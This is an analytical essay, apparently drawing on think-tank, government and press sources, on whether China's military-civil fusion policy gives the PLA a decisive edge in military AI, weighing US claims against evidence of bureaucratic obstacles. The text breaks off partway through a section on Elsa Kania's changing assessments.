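# Does military-civil fusion give China a decisive advantage in military AI?

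## What military-civil fusion is and what Beijing expects of it

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Chinese state's policy of joining the country's civilian and defence economies. The state wants companies, universities, investors and local governments to help equip the armed forces, and it wants military research to benefit the civilian economy in return. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, made the policy a national strategy in 2015. It covers shipbuilding, space, biotechnology, logistics and other fields, but much of the argument abroad is about artificial intelligence (AI). Many US officials believe that MCF gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, an advantage in AI that the United States cannot match.

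Whether fusion gives China a decisive advantage in military AI combines three questions, and people who disagree are often answering different ones. Does China join its civilian and military sectors better than the United States does? Does the policy give the PLA better AI than it would otherwise have? Is any resulting advantage large enough to decide a military contest? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The PLA might gain a lot from the policy and still trail the US armed forces. It might also get good AI from Chinese companies that would have sold it anyway, in which case the policy deserves little of the credit. And a lead in AI could matter little in a war that depended mainly on ships, missiles and stocks of ammunition.

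AI makes military-civil fusion urgent because most of the technology comes from commercial companies. According to an analysis in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, new technology mostly spread from military to civilian use in the twentieth century, but disruptive change now usually starts on the civilian side (cited in Lafferty 2019, *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*). The PLA has committed itself to "intelligentization", its word for modernizing through AI and related technologies after earlier phases of mechanization and informatization. Its own institutes and the state arms makers cannot supply all the technology this requires. Chinese leaders would also rather share resources between the civilian and military economies than raise the defence budget steeply. Chinese analysts put the cost of developing a fourth-generation fighter at 10 to 40 billion yuan, and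 the leaders commonly blame the Soviet collapse partly on an attempt to match US military spending.

### From arms factories making motorcycles to a national strategy

The idea is much older than Xi, which is the first point the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) makes in its list of misconceptions about the policy. *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology* (Stone, 2021) traces a family of slogans, built from the characters *jun* (military) and *min* (civilian, or the people), back to Mao Zedong in the 1940s. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms from 1978, transfers went almost entirely from the military to the civilian side. Deng wanted arms factories to give at least half of their capacity to civilian goods, and in 1985 he told the military leadership to be patient for a few years while the economy grew. During the 1980s the defence industry spent more than 3 billion yuan on 475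 civilian production lines. Some of its firms became household names, including Jialing (motorcycles), Changan (cars) and Changhong (televisions).

Jiang Zemin, Deng's successor, kept economic growth as the top priority but began to reverse the flow between the military and civilian sectors, with a slogan about locating military potential in civilian capabilities. In 2007, according to Tobin, Goldman and Kurata's *Beyond Fusion* (2024), Hu Jintao urged the country to pursue "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics", replacing the older term *jiehe* (combination) with *ronghe* (fusion). Stone quotes an executive of China's state aero-engine company who likened the first to a mechanical merger and the second to a chemical reaction. Hu's version covered capital, people, facilities and information as well as technology, but he did not manage to get the ministries and the military to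 coordinate.

In March 2015 Xi announced that fusion would be a national strategy, and the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, approved this a year later. In January 2017 the party created a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, chaired by Xi. Its original members, Lafferty notes, included three more of the seven men on the Politburo's Standing Committee and both vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The new commission's purpose was to provide the seniority that earlier bodies lacked. Until then, the highest body working solely on integration had been a department inside the industry ministry, with no power over the higher-ranking agencies it was meant to bring together. A coordinating group set up in 2012 included officials from 23 departments, but all held equal rank, so none could settle a dispute.

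Military-civil fusion draws partly on an American model. Scholars use "civil-military integration" as the general term for how far any country's defence and commercial sectors share technology, people, facilities and money. Chinese researchers in the field know the 1994 report on the subject by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment well. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes fusion as an attempt to reproduce certain American strengths through state direction. The role of the party and the state in driving fusion sets it apart from integration in other countries.

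### A ladder of integration

Chinese political slogans rarely come with official definitions, and this one is no exception. The vagueness has practical effects. An annual report overseen by two Chinese government agencies found, according to Lafferty, that some people took any contact at all between civilian and military bodies as proof that integration was succeeding. Cheung and Hagt (2020), in *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration*, offer a better yardstick. The two are long-standing students of China's defence economy, and they grade integration by how much the two sides collaborate and how much efficiency and innovation they gain from it. From the bottom up, with an example for each rung:

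- Separation. The defence and civilian economies have nothing to do with each other. This was roughly China's condition in the 1960s and 1970s, when the leadership wanted secrecy and put arms production first.
- Conversion. Arms factories turn spare capacity over to consumer goods, as Jialing did with motorcycles. The factories survive, but they learn little from civilian industry because they are competing with it, mostly in simple products.
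- Spin-off and spin-on. Spin-off is military technology moving into civilian use. BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, began as a military project and now has commercial users. Spin-on is the reverse: Tobin and colleagues mention robot dogs, a commercial product, which the Chinese military used to bark orders at residents during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Dual-use programmes. The state funds research that it means from the start to serve both sides. The 863 Program, a national high-technology effort that got under way in the late 1980s, is the standard case. Such programmes need real cooperation, but usually only within the technologies they cover.
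- Civilian participation in defence work. Companies outside the defence industry take military contracts. In January 2015 the PLA opened a website for procurement notices, and it put more than 1,000 projects out to competitive bid in both 2016 and 2017. In Cheung and Hagt's account most of these companies were still making components, three or four tiers below the main contractor.
- Full fusion. A single industrial base produces for the military or the civilian market as needed. No country-wide example exists, and Cheung and Hagt call it a long-term aspiration. Shipbuilding comes nearest: the aircraft carrier *Fujian* shares assembly facilities with merchant ships, some of them for foreign customers.

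A country can stand on several rungs at once, and China does. The ladder measures integration, which is not the same as military capability. A PLA institute that downloads a published AI model and adapts it is practising spin-on. This may be very effective, but it requires no collaboration between the military and civilian sides and no fusion policy. A low place on the ladder would therefore count against China on the first of the three questions but would not answer the second.

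### What the official documents promise for AI

The main public text is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), lists "strengthen military-civilian integration in the AI domain" as one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted regular communication among research institutes, universities, companies and the military industry. It also wanted civilian researchers to join major defence projects and military AI to find civilian uses. The military applications it named were support for command and decision-making, "military deduction" (a literal translation of the Chinese term for wargaming and simulation), and defence equipment. Common technical standards and shared research platforms would connect civilian and military work.

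The plan's passage on fusion gives instructions without figures or dates, and it describes no system already in military hands. The economic sections are more specific. They call for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The plan also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Those weaknesses describe China's starting point in 2017, so they don't show how well the effort has worked since.

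Government agencies and cities turned the national aims into plans of their own. Also in 2017, the science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm issued a joint five-year plan for fusion in research. According to Cheung and Hagt's summary, it provided for an integrated system of advanced research in AI and seven other fields, including quantum technology and biotechnology, "to capture commanding heights of international competition". The government of Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, drafted a plan for fusion in "intelligent technologies" expressly to meet the requirements of the national AI plan (*Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects*, translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET). By late 2018, almost every province had a government investment fund dedicated to fusion,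 and the funds were together worth more than 260 billion yuan, or about 40 billion dollars. It is not possible to tell from this total how much of the money reached AI or the PLA.

Xi's own statements are broader than this. Taken together, his speeches present fusion as a remedy for weakness at least as much as a source of strength. In the 2015 announcement, he linked the strategy to a race for "the strategic high ground" in science and technology. A year later he warned that other countries still controlled the core technologies in key fields, and he has complained that officials were not pursuing integration intensely enough.

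### The name fades and the aim stays

From 2019, Chinese officials used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. Tobin and colleagues attribute the initial decline to American criticism and warn against reading it as a retreat from the policy. Officials have occasionally used the term again since 2022, but they now mostly use a longer phrase, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which some translators render as "integrated national strategic *system* and capabilities".

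The phrase was not new either. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, a history of it from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports that Xi used an early form in August 2016, at the headquarters of the PLA's Strategic Support Force, and again at the party congresses of 2017 and 2022. Cheung and Hagt trace it back to the March 2015 speech, as the goal that fusion was meant to reach. If they are right, officials now call the policy by its goal instead of its means, and little else has changed.

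Tai Ming Cheung now thinks that military-civil fusion has a successor, which Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes as bigger and broader. It would pool the most strategic parts of the economy, technology, the military and the security services to prepare for possible war. Cheung dates Xi's first public discussion of the concept to 8 March 2023, in a speech to military delegates at the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The phrase had already appeared in two congress reports, so this presumably means the first time that Xi explained it. China Daily's *Build up strategic capabilities, Xi says* (2023) gives a milder official purpose, which is to "better coordinate economic development and defense needs". Xi told the delegates that "the key … is about integration", according to state television as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023*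 (2023). The priorities Cheung draws from the speech include a sturdier defence industry and supply chains, larger strategic reserves, and support for the PLA's goals for 2027, its centenary.

It is hard to find out how the scheme is run, and Cheung calls it a black box. Cheung relies on a PLA scholar for the claim that Xi's 2017 commission is in charge of designing and supervising it. If that is right, the same body runs the policy under both names, which is the best reason to treat the two as one line of policy.

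The new phrase is still in use. China Daily's *Military deputies discuss Xi's speech at annual legislative session* (2026) lists stronger "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" among the deputies' priorities. The same session of the legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which has a chapter under that heading. But Xi's speech to the military delegates in March 2026 dealt with loyalty, corruption and the policing of funds, and Xinhua's report, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026), does not mention fusion under either name.

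In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang (2026) compared the new plan's defence chapters with those of the previous two plans. Unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources and an "intelligentized" military system all appear for the first time in a Xi-era plan. So do improved "green channels", fast-track procedures for bringing advanced civilian technology into the PLA. Much of the rest, such as common standards and resource sharing between the military and local authorities, carries over from earlier plans.

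Much less has been reported about results than about aims. Lafferty observed in 2019 that Chinese experts still discussed the savings from integration "in aspirational rather than empirical terms", and the available figures mostly count activities such as projects put out to bid, funds set up and plans issued. Tang reads the repetition in the latest plan as a sign that earlier efforts fell short, but also expects a large gain in combat power if officials carry this one out. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since it is routine in Chinese five-year plans. The green channels are stronger evidence, because the leadership would have little need for an exceptional route for civilian technology if the ordinary one worked.

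## The case that fusion gives China an advantage

Xi's complaints about slow progress have done little to reassure Washington. Americans who see fusion as a Chinese advantage base their case on how the two countries are organized, and seldom point to weapons fusion has produced. They consider how much of the technology industry the PLA can draw on, whether Chinese companies can refuse to take part, what China can learn from abroad, and how reluctant American companies are to work for the Pentagon. The case took shape during the first Trump administration. Vice President Mike Pence, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and other senior officials used fusion to justify a broad range of policies, according to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021).

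### A whole technology industry to draw on

AI moves between civilian and military uses more easily than most technology does, so a country with a large commercial AI sector can draw on it for military AI, provided its armed forces have access. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, gives two examples. Chinese drone companies are already world-class at flying AI-dependent swarms, a technique Stokes thought the PLA could adopt quickly. China's domestic surveillance apparatus has also produced image-recognition systems and vast amounts of training data, which probably help the PLA sift its own intelligence.

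The best-known warning is the March 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commissioners credited China with "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade. They also thought the US military could lose its technical edge in that period unless it adopted AI faster.

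Fusion plays a small part in the commission's summaries of its own case. The executive summary does not mention it. The summary of the chapter on competition, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, mentions it only to reject "China-style 'military-civil fusion'" as a model, along with central planning and a state-run economy. The commissioners wanted a technology council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, and 32 billion dollars a year for non-defence AI research by 2026.

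Schmidt emphasised the contrast between the two systems more when speaking for himself. In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) told the Senate that American technology companies are "not instruments of state power". He did not expect them to match China's resources alone, and he called for a "hybrid approach" that would align government and business more closely. The Peninsula reported that he referred explicitly to fusion at a House hearing in May 2023. He said that China was investing far more than the United States in AI for defence and that its commercial companies were also working closely with the military, though he still put the United States "slightly ahead".

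The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has been more definite about results. Its *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) found that fusion "has made rapid progress in AI for defense applications by leveraging commercial advances". *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) added that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for the commission, is more about industry than fusion, but it suggests how far the reserve might extend. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Factories, logistics networks and robot makers can then use AI cheaply, and they generate real-world data as they do so.

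Most of this evidence is about what the PLA could use rather than what it does use. In early 2024, Stokes found little public information about specific AI systems that the PLA had fielded, and he called the scope of fusion "ambiguous in practice". He also listed obstacles inside the armed forces, including a shortage of skilled operators, rivalry between services, corruption, and commanders who might distrust a system they could not explain. The Review Commission's finding of rapid progress is firmer, but the investment and procurement patterns it cited as support concerned the PLA's aims. In the same list of findings, the commission described a defence industry "dominated by state-owned monopolies and plagued by inefficiency". Both findings can be right if the PLA gets its AI from outside those monopolies.

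Other militaries can draw on commercial AI too. Schmidt told senators in 2021 that much of the new technology the Pentagon needed was already on the commercial market, and that it should "buy more of it". He also told them to expect China to adopt open-source AI as soon as it appeared, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese open-weight models are likewise as available to the US armed forces as to the PLA. Access to commercial AI therefore gives China an edge only if the PLA turns it into working systems faster than its rivals do.

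### Companies that cannot refuse

Fusion might also give China an advantage by giving its military access to civilian technology. Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, argued in speeches in 2018 that any technology within China's reach would end up serving the military if officials thought it useful. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further in January 2020, telling an audience in San Francisco that Chinese law requires companies and researchers to share technology with the armed forces.

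Similar claims are still current. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report from June 2026, describes a party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Defense Department updated its list of Chinese military companies the same month. Its statement, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, described fusion as a way for the PLA to acquire technology from companies, universities and research programmes "that appear to be civilian entities".

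Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, the statute people usually cite, obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request that help, and Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing them. A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse a demand for data or network access. But these articles cover intelligence work, and they do not require a company to hand its research to the PLA, bid for military contracts or write targeting software.

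Other laws come closer to the general peacetime duty to share technology that Pompeo described, but even together they don't create one. The National Security Law of 2015 includes a duty to give necessary support to military bodies, and the National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization. Ford's version holds up better because it rests on officials' power over companies rather than on any one statute. Party and state officials influence licences, credit and prosecutions, and a company that defied them could not count on an independent court.

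The value of compulsion in AI is less clear. A state can order a company to hand over a trained model, but engineers must then keep adapting it to classified data, testing it with the units that will use it, and repairing it when it fails. Officials cannot easily tell whether a reluctant supplier has sent its best people. A company that expects the state to take its technology also has reason to conceal it or avoid defence-related work. Coercion can therefore get the PLA a product while destroying the trust that lasting cooperation needs. CNAS (2020) took a similar view of China's "bureaucratic and authoritarian approach", and warned that the United States could harm itself by overreacting.

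China's use of provincial fusion funds, open tenders and fast-track channels also suggests that Beijing can't get what it wants from companies simply by ordering it.

The contrast with the United States has also become less clear. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its model for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of American citizens. The government publicly broke with the company, and the dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Anthropic could refuse and then go to court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the PLA, but the case shows that an American company's refusal can bring a serious conflict with the state.

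### Knowledge from abroad

Fusion also worries foreign governments because it makes civilian partners in China harder to trust. A university laboratory or start-up may pass on to the military what it learns from a foreign colleague, investor or supplier. In 2023 the Review Commission called this a "unique challenge" for export controls, because they usually depend on knowing the end user. It was also concerned about investment, because investors often bring technical expertise, management skill and business contacts, which customs checks cannot stop.

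The *China Defence Universities Tracker*, first published in 2019 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, is the best-known attempt to grade the risk from universities. It covers nearly 100 civilian universities as well as military and security institutions, and rates each one from low to very high risk. The ratings reflect an institution's links to the armed forces and security agencies, its defence laboratories and research fields, its clearance for classified weapons work, and any record of espionage or export violations. The highest category includes the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with long and close ties to the arms industry. ASPI also linked at least 15 civilian universities to cyberattacks, illegal exports or espionage.

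These ratings help universities decide whom to work with, but they measure an institution's ties, not what any one project gave the PLA. A mathematician at a very-high-risk university may do work with no military value, and a low-risk university may employ someone whose work has a great deal. Much academic AI research is also public, so the PLA can read it without a foreign co-author.

The House select committee on China reported in February 2024 that five American venture capital firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies working on critical technologies, including AI. According to CNAS (2024), the committee's earlier hearings and investigations had revealed that neither the US government nor American business fully grasped the risks of investing in China. American capital thus helped build an industry that the PLA can draw on, although the investment totals don't show how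 much of the money reached military projects.

European analysts tend to separate technology leakage from the question of whether fusion works. In a 2018 paper on China's pursuit of dual-use technology, Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and Helena Legarda of MERICS, a German research institute on China, focused on Europe's exposure through investment and research ties. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne in Paris also treats technology transfer as a problem for European policy in its own right. They are right to separate the two questions, because a sensor design that leaks to one competent weapons institute can do harm even if the rest of the policy is a bureaucratic failure.

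For the same reason, leakage is poor evidence that fusion gives China an advantage. States without a fusion policy also collect foreign technology, as the Soviet Union did on a large scale. China depends less on foreign research than it once did. The 2024 edition of a separate ASPI tracker, which counts highly cited papers, ranked China first in 57 of 64 technologies.

Cutting academic and business ties with China would also have drawbacks. The NSCAI described these ties as often mutually beneficial and recommended "targeted disentanglement" instead of a general break. FDD (2023), a more hawkish Washington think tank, drew a different conclusion from these ties. It argued in testimony to Congress that Cold War-style containment would not work against China and that fusion called for a new strategic response.

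### The argument from Silicon Valley

American defence-technology founders and investors cite fusion when they criticise American companies for refusing military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, attacked the decision in the *New York Times* in August 2019. Thiel wrote that Google had opened an AI laboratory in China, where fusion required all research to be shared with the PLA, while withdrawing from work for the US military. He overstated what Chinese law requires as much as Pompeo had, but the comparison was effective.

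Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff make the case at greater length in *Unit X* (2024). Both helped build the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology quickly. They argue that the United States has the better technology companies, but that the Pentagon's slow purchasing and the industry's distrust keep the companies and the military from working together. They see the problem as urgent partly because China has a policy of closing the gap between its own companies and military.

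Many of the people who make this argument would profit if Washington accepted it. Palantir sells software to the US armed forces, and Thiel's venture fund was an early backer of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Shah later co-founded an investment firm that specializes in defence technology. Fortune (2020) noted that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and had a "huge holding" in Google's parent company while he was warning about China. The magazine said that he and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears to win more public money for AI. The NSCAI's members also included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which sell cloud computing to the government. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized the commission's report for fuelling an arms race.

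People who have sold technology to the Pentagon know its failings well, but their financial interest gives them a reason to describe Chinese integration as smoother than it is. That interest does not make their claims false. Their remedy hardly depends on the description, because if the Pentagon takes too long to buy good software, it should buy faster whether fusion succeeds or fails.

### How the companies contest the label

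Section 1260H of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Defense Department to publish, every year until the end of 2030, a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can qualify because China's military owns or controls it, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can count as a contributor if, for example, it is affiliated with China's industry ministry (even through a research project), is located in a fusion zone, is licensed to produce arms, or advertises on a military procurement site.

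The list began as a reporting exercise, but Congress has since attached penalties to it. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 the restrictions are due to cover purchases through other suppliers. The department added 65 entities in June 2026, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and removed 10 companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). By August the list covered 188 companies, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (Xiao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

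Companies on the Pentagon's list usually deny any military role, and several have sued. The phone maker Xiaomi was the first to win, in a case about an earlier list that barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. The Pentagon's evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment in 5G and AI. In March 2021 a federal judge in Washington found this evidence too weak and suspended the designation, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

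Hesai, which makes lidar sensors for cars, has fought its listing for longer. The department listed it in January 2024. That August, WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* cited a *Financial Times* report that government lawyers doubted they could defend the decision. In October the department took Hesai off the list and put it back within hours on new grounds. Hesai's lawyer describes the episode in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026).

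In July 2025, a district court upheld Hesai's new listing as a Chinese military company. The judge first had to work out what a "military-civil fusion contributor" is, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). EVMagz reported that the decision relied on lidar's usefulness to both civilian and military systems and on Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies.

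The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that judgment on 18 August. It held that the department had violated Hesai's right to due process by not giving the company a chance to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The judges left the listing in place while the department repeats the procedure. Hesai says it is an independent company making civilian lidar and that the listing has no proper basis, according to ifeng's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026).

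The drone maker DJI, which the department listed in October 2022, lost in the same district court in September 2025. On 14 August 2026 the appeals court partly reversed that ruling too. According to DroneLife, it rejected most of DJI's arguments but found that the department had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industrial base. The district court may now look for a reason in the classified record. DJI remains on the list, and the department relisted it in June 2026 with additional reasons that the appeals court did not assess. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) reports that the company calls itself non-military and says it has condemned the use of its drones in combat and worked to prevent it.

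These rulings settle less about fusion than either side's publicity suggests. The appeals court found faults of procedure and explanation but did not clear Hesai or DJI of helping the PLA. The 2025 judgment against Hesai rested partly on lidar's potential military uses. Hesai's lawyer argued on appeal that the government's reading of the statute could cover almost any technology company operating in China, including American ones. If the reading is that broad, being on the list is weak evidence that a company has supplied the PLA.

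The lawsuit most closely related to AI is still at an early stage. Alibaba, which develops AI models and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, sued the Pentagon in June 2026 over its place on a blacklist of companies linked to China's military. It argues that its operations are commercial and unconnected to the military (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not deny Pentagon contracts to companies merely because they share a lobbying firm with Alibaba (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The ruling lets Alibaba rehire the dozens of lobbyists it had dropped by then, but the company remains on the list.

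## The case that fusion works poorly and that the United States integrates more

Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies took part in defence work, mainly in supporting roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010, according to CNAS. So low a share suggests that Chinese officials cannot direct the whole technology industry into military work. Scholars of China's defence industry think the share is low because fusion needs the cooperation of organizations that stand to lose from it, and hardly anyone below Xi has the rank to overrule them.

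### Who outranks whom

SASTIND, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, regulates China's arms makers. It has little sway over the state-owned defence conglomerates because an official's power over an organization in the Chinese system depends heavily on relative rank, and Cheung and Hagt point out that the conglomerates rank above SASTIND. When Cheung and Hagt were writing, eleven conglomerates ran most of China's military research and production, with 1.85 million employees and more than 300 research institutes. They earned just 1.7 percent on their assets and had a lot to lose from open competition.

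City governments do much of the practical work of fusion, but a city ranks far below the conglomerate whose factory stands on its land. The PLA, which should gain most from the policy, is hardly present at this level. Provincial military commands might have represented its interests, but the 2015 military reforms narrowed their role, and the officers stationed at factories are there to check quality and specifications. Cheung and Hagt also found in 2020 that Xi's central commission had no counterparts at lower levels of government. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), congressional testimony by an American specialist in Chinese military technology, reports that provinces have since copied the commission's structure and that even some cities have bodies of their own. Kania could not establish how well these bodies coordinate. A provincial committee may have enough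 rank to bargain with a conglomerate, but a city committee probably does not.

Technology companies and defence conglomerates are also often in different places. Shenzhen is home to Huawei and Tencent and has much of the technology the PLA wants, but no major defence conglomerates or institutes for its companies to work with. Beijing has the companies, conglomerates and institutes, but the city, its districts and its main science park each run fusion offices with competing interests. Private companies across the country mostly make components, well below the main contractor in the supply chain.

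### Seventy percent fused

Mianyang, a city in the interior province of Sichuan, shows how local officials can report great success under these conditions. China's nuclear weapons designers are based there, and the state made the city's science park its first designated site for fusion. An 18-member group of officials from different ministries, led by a vice-premier, oversees the park. In 2015 Mianyang's party secretary announced that the park had produced 150 billion yuan of fusion output and reached a 70 percent "degree" of fusion.

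Cheung and Hagt found that the city had calculated this rate by dividing the park's output by the whole city's, which implies a city total of about 214 billion yuan. The rate therefore doesn't measure whether civilian companies and weapons institutes worked together. A television made in the park raises it, while a software company elsewhere in the city lowers it by selling to the PLA, because those sales add only to the city's total. Much of the park's output was simple consumer goods made by defence firms or by firms with only a remote connection to defence. Cheung and Hagt judged actual integration in Mianyang to be low. The weapons academy far outranks the city, and local industry has little that the academy needs.

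Other cities and provinces use similarly crude methods. Official reports on China's first home-built aircraft carrier gave a fusion rate of about 80 percent, also without explaining what the number measured. National figures are more informative. Chinese military institutions reported that two-thirds of the enterprises approved for defence work were civilian and that a third of those were private. Private companies therefore made up only about two-ninths of the total, and the figures don't show whether they designed systems or supplied simple parts.

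Cheung and Hagt propose looking for a private company that acts as lead integrator of a major weapon system, a test that is harder to inflate. The lead integrator is the main contractor, which combines parts, subsystems and software from many suppliers into a working weapon. A private company could get that role only if political leaders had backed it against the conglomerates, so a single case would be evidence of real reform. Cheung and Hagt knew of none in 2020, although the TB-001, a large military drone, may be a later exception.

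It is a good test of whether the conglomerates have lost their monopoly, but a weaker one for AI, because a company can supply the software that finds targets in drone footage without building drones. Cheung and Hagt noted that private companies were starting to engage seriously in AI, robotics and a few other new fields, but could not tell how much those companies were doing.

### A larger arms industry without more private suppliers

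Cheung's more recent work puts less weight on the obstacles. In 2025 Cheung described China as preparing its whole economy for armed conflict, following Xi's call in May 2023 for "extreme thinking". Four officials with close ties to the arms industry, nearly a fifth of the Politburo's members, joined it in 2022. People with defence-industry backgrounds held the top party post in six provincial-level governments and the governorship in a seventh. Cheung saw growing evidence that much of the arms industry was working at a wartime pace.

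The earlier diagnosis may still hold. In 2020 Cheung and Hagt saw the arms makers' rising political profile as a source of their power to resist change. The later promotions could either help Xi mobilize industry or protect the conglomerates from competitors. Cheung also finds, more relevantly for AI, that since the early 2020s the authorities have run a separate track for emerging technologies alongside the traditional arms industry. That would let them bypass the conglomerates without reforming them first. But Cheung considers the broader programme still in its infancy, so it is too early to credit it with results.

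Faster military modernization is not in itself evidence that fusion works. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, credits the policy with speeding up modernization. Yet Cheung and Hagt found that China's arms makers were already producing better weapons, and doing so faster, while private participation remained shallow. One reason for the improvement was that listed companies, most of them controlled by the arms conglomerates or other state bodies, raised an estimated 63 billion dollars between 2010 and 2016. This officially counts as fusion because civilian capital is paying for defence, but it may also have strengthened the monopolies that fusion was supposed to open up.

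### What Chinese analysts complain about

Chinese writers often criticise fusion more bluntly than foreign ones do. The experts Kania cites list poor coordination at the top, a defence market that remains too closed, too little sharing of resources and a weak legal basis. Companies complain about licences, and a Beijing law firm cited high entry barriers, overlapping authorities, slow applications and the cost of keeping a licence. The state has since reduced the number of certificates from four to three. By 2018 about 2,300 private companies held one of the main permits for making military equipment, a small number given the size of China's private sector.

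Foreign investment is another barrier, particularly in AI. In 2021 CNAS reported that companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the licences they needed to participate fully. The rule would exclude many of China's leading technology companies unless officials made exceptions. Some of the companies with the best AI were therefore among the hardest for the PLA to hire, at least openly.

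Secrecy keeps some private companies out of defence work. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a roundtable by Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021), Zi Yang argued that the authorities have to reveal some of the defence industry's needs to attract private companies, but that the state usually puts security first when the two aims conflict. Yoram Evron found that fusion had not significantly improved the PLA's purchasing system, and saw its main immediate benefit as the introduction of advanced foreign know-how into high-priority weapons.

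The complaint about law seems to conflict with Pompeo's claim that Chinese law compels companies to share technology. Chinese experts have wanted a fusion law for years, partly to settle who owns the intellectual property when a company and a military institute work together. The legislature put one on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had not passed it when Kania testified in 2023.

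Chinese analysts have also estimated China's integration at 30 to 40 percent of the American level. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looked for the source of this estimate but could not trace it to any method, so it is best read as an opinion. The opinion is common, though. CNAS found that Chinese leaders and experts regarded the United States as the most "fused" country. Some of them may do so out of self-interest, since reformers and agencies seeking funds benefit from describing the gap as large, much as American defence investors benefit from describing China as ahead.

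### Kania's changing assessment

Elsa Kania's view has shifted over the years, and each of her assessments measures something slightly different. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) wrote that fusion could let the PLA "take full advantage of private sector progress in AI". She added that closer collaboration among universities, industry and the military might also give China a critical edge in putting new technology to use. This was a judgement about potential, made when Xi's fusion commission was less than a year old.

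In January 2021 Kania and Lorand Laskai, writing for CNAS, called the belief in a clear and perhaps decisive Chinese advantage a myth. They wrote that fusion was "primarily aspirational" and that Xi's emphasis on it reflected the weaknesses of the Chinese system. They contrasted it with the American record, in which government and private industry together produced the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft. They did not rule out a long-term Chinese advantage, since an authoritarian state can direct large sums towards a goal for many years.

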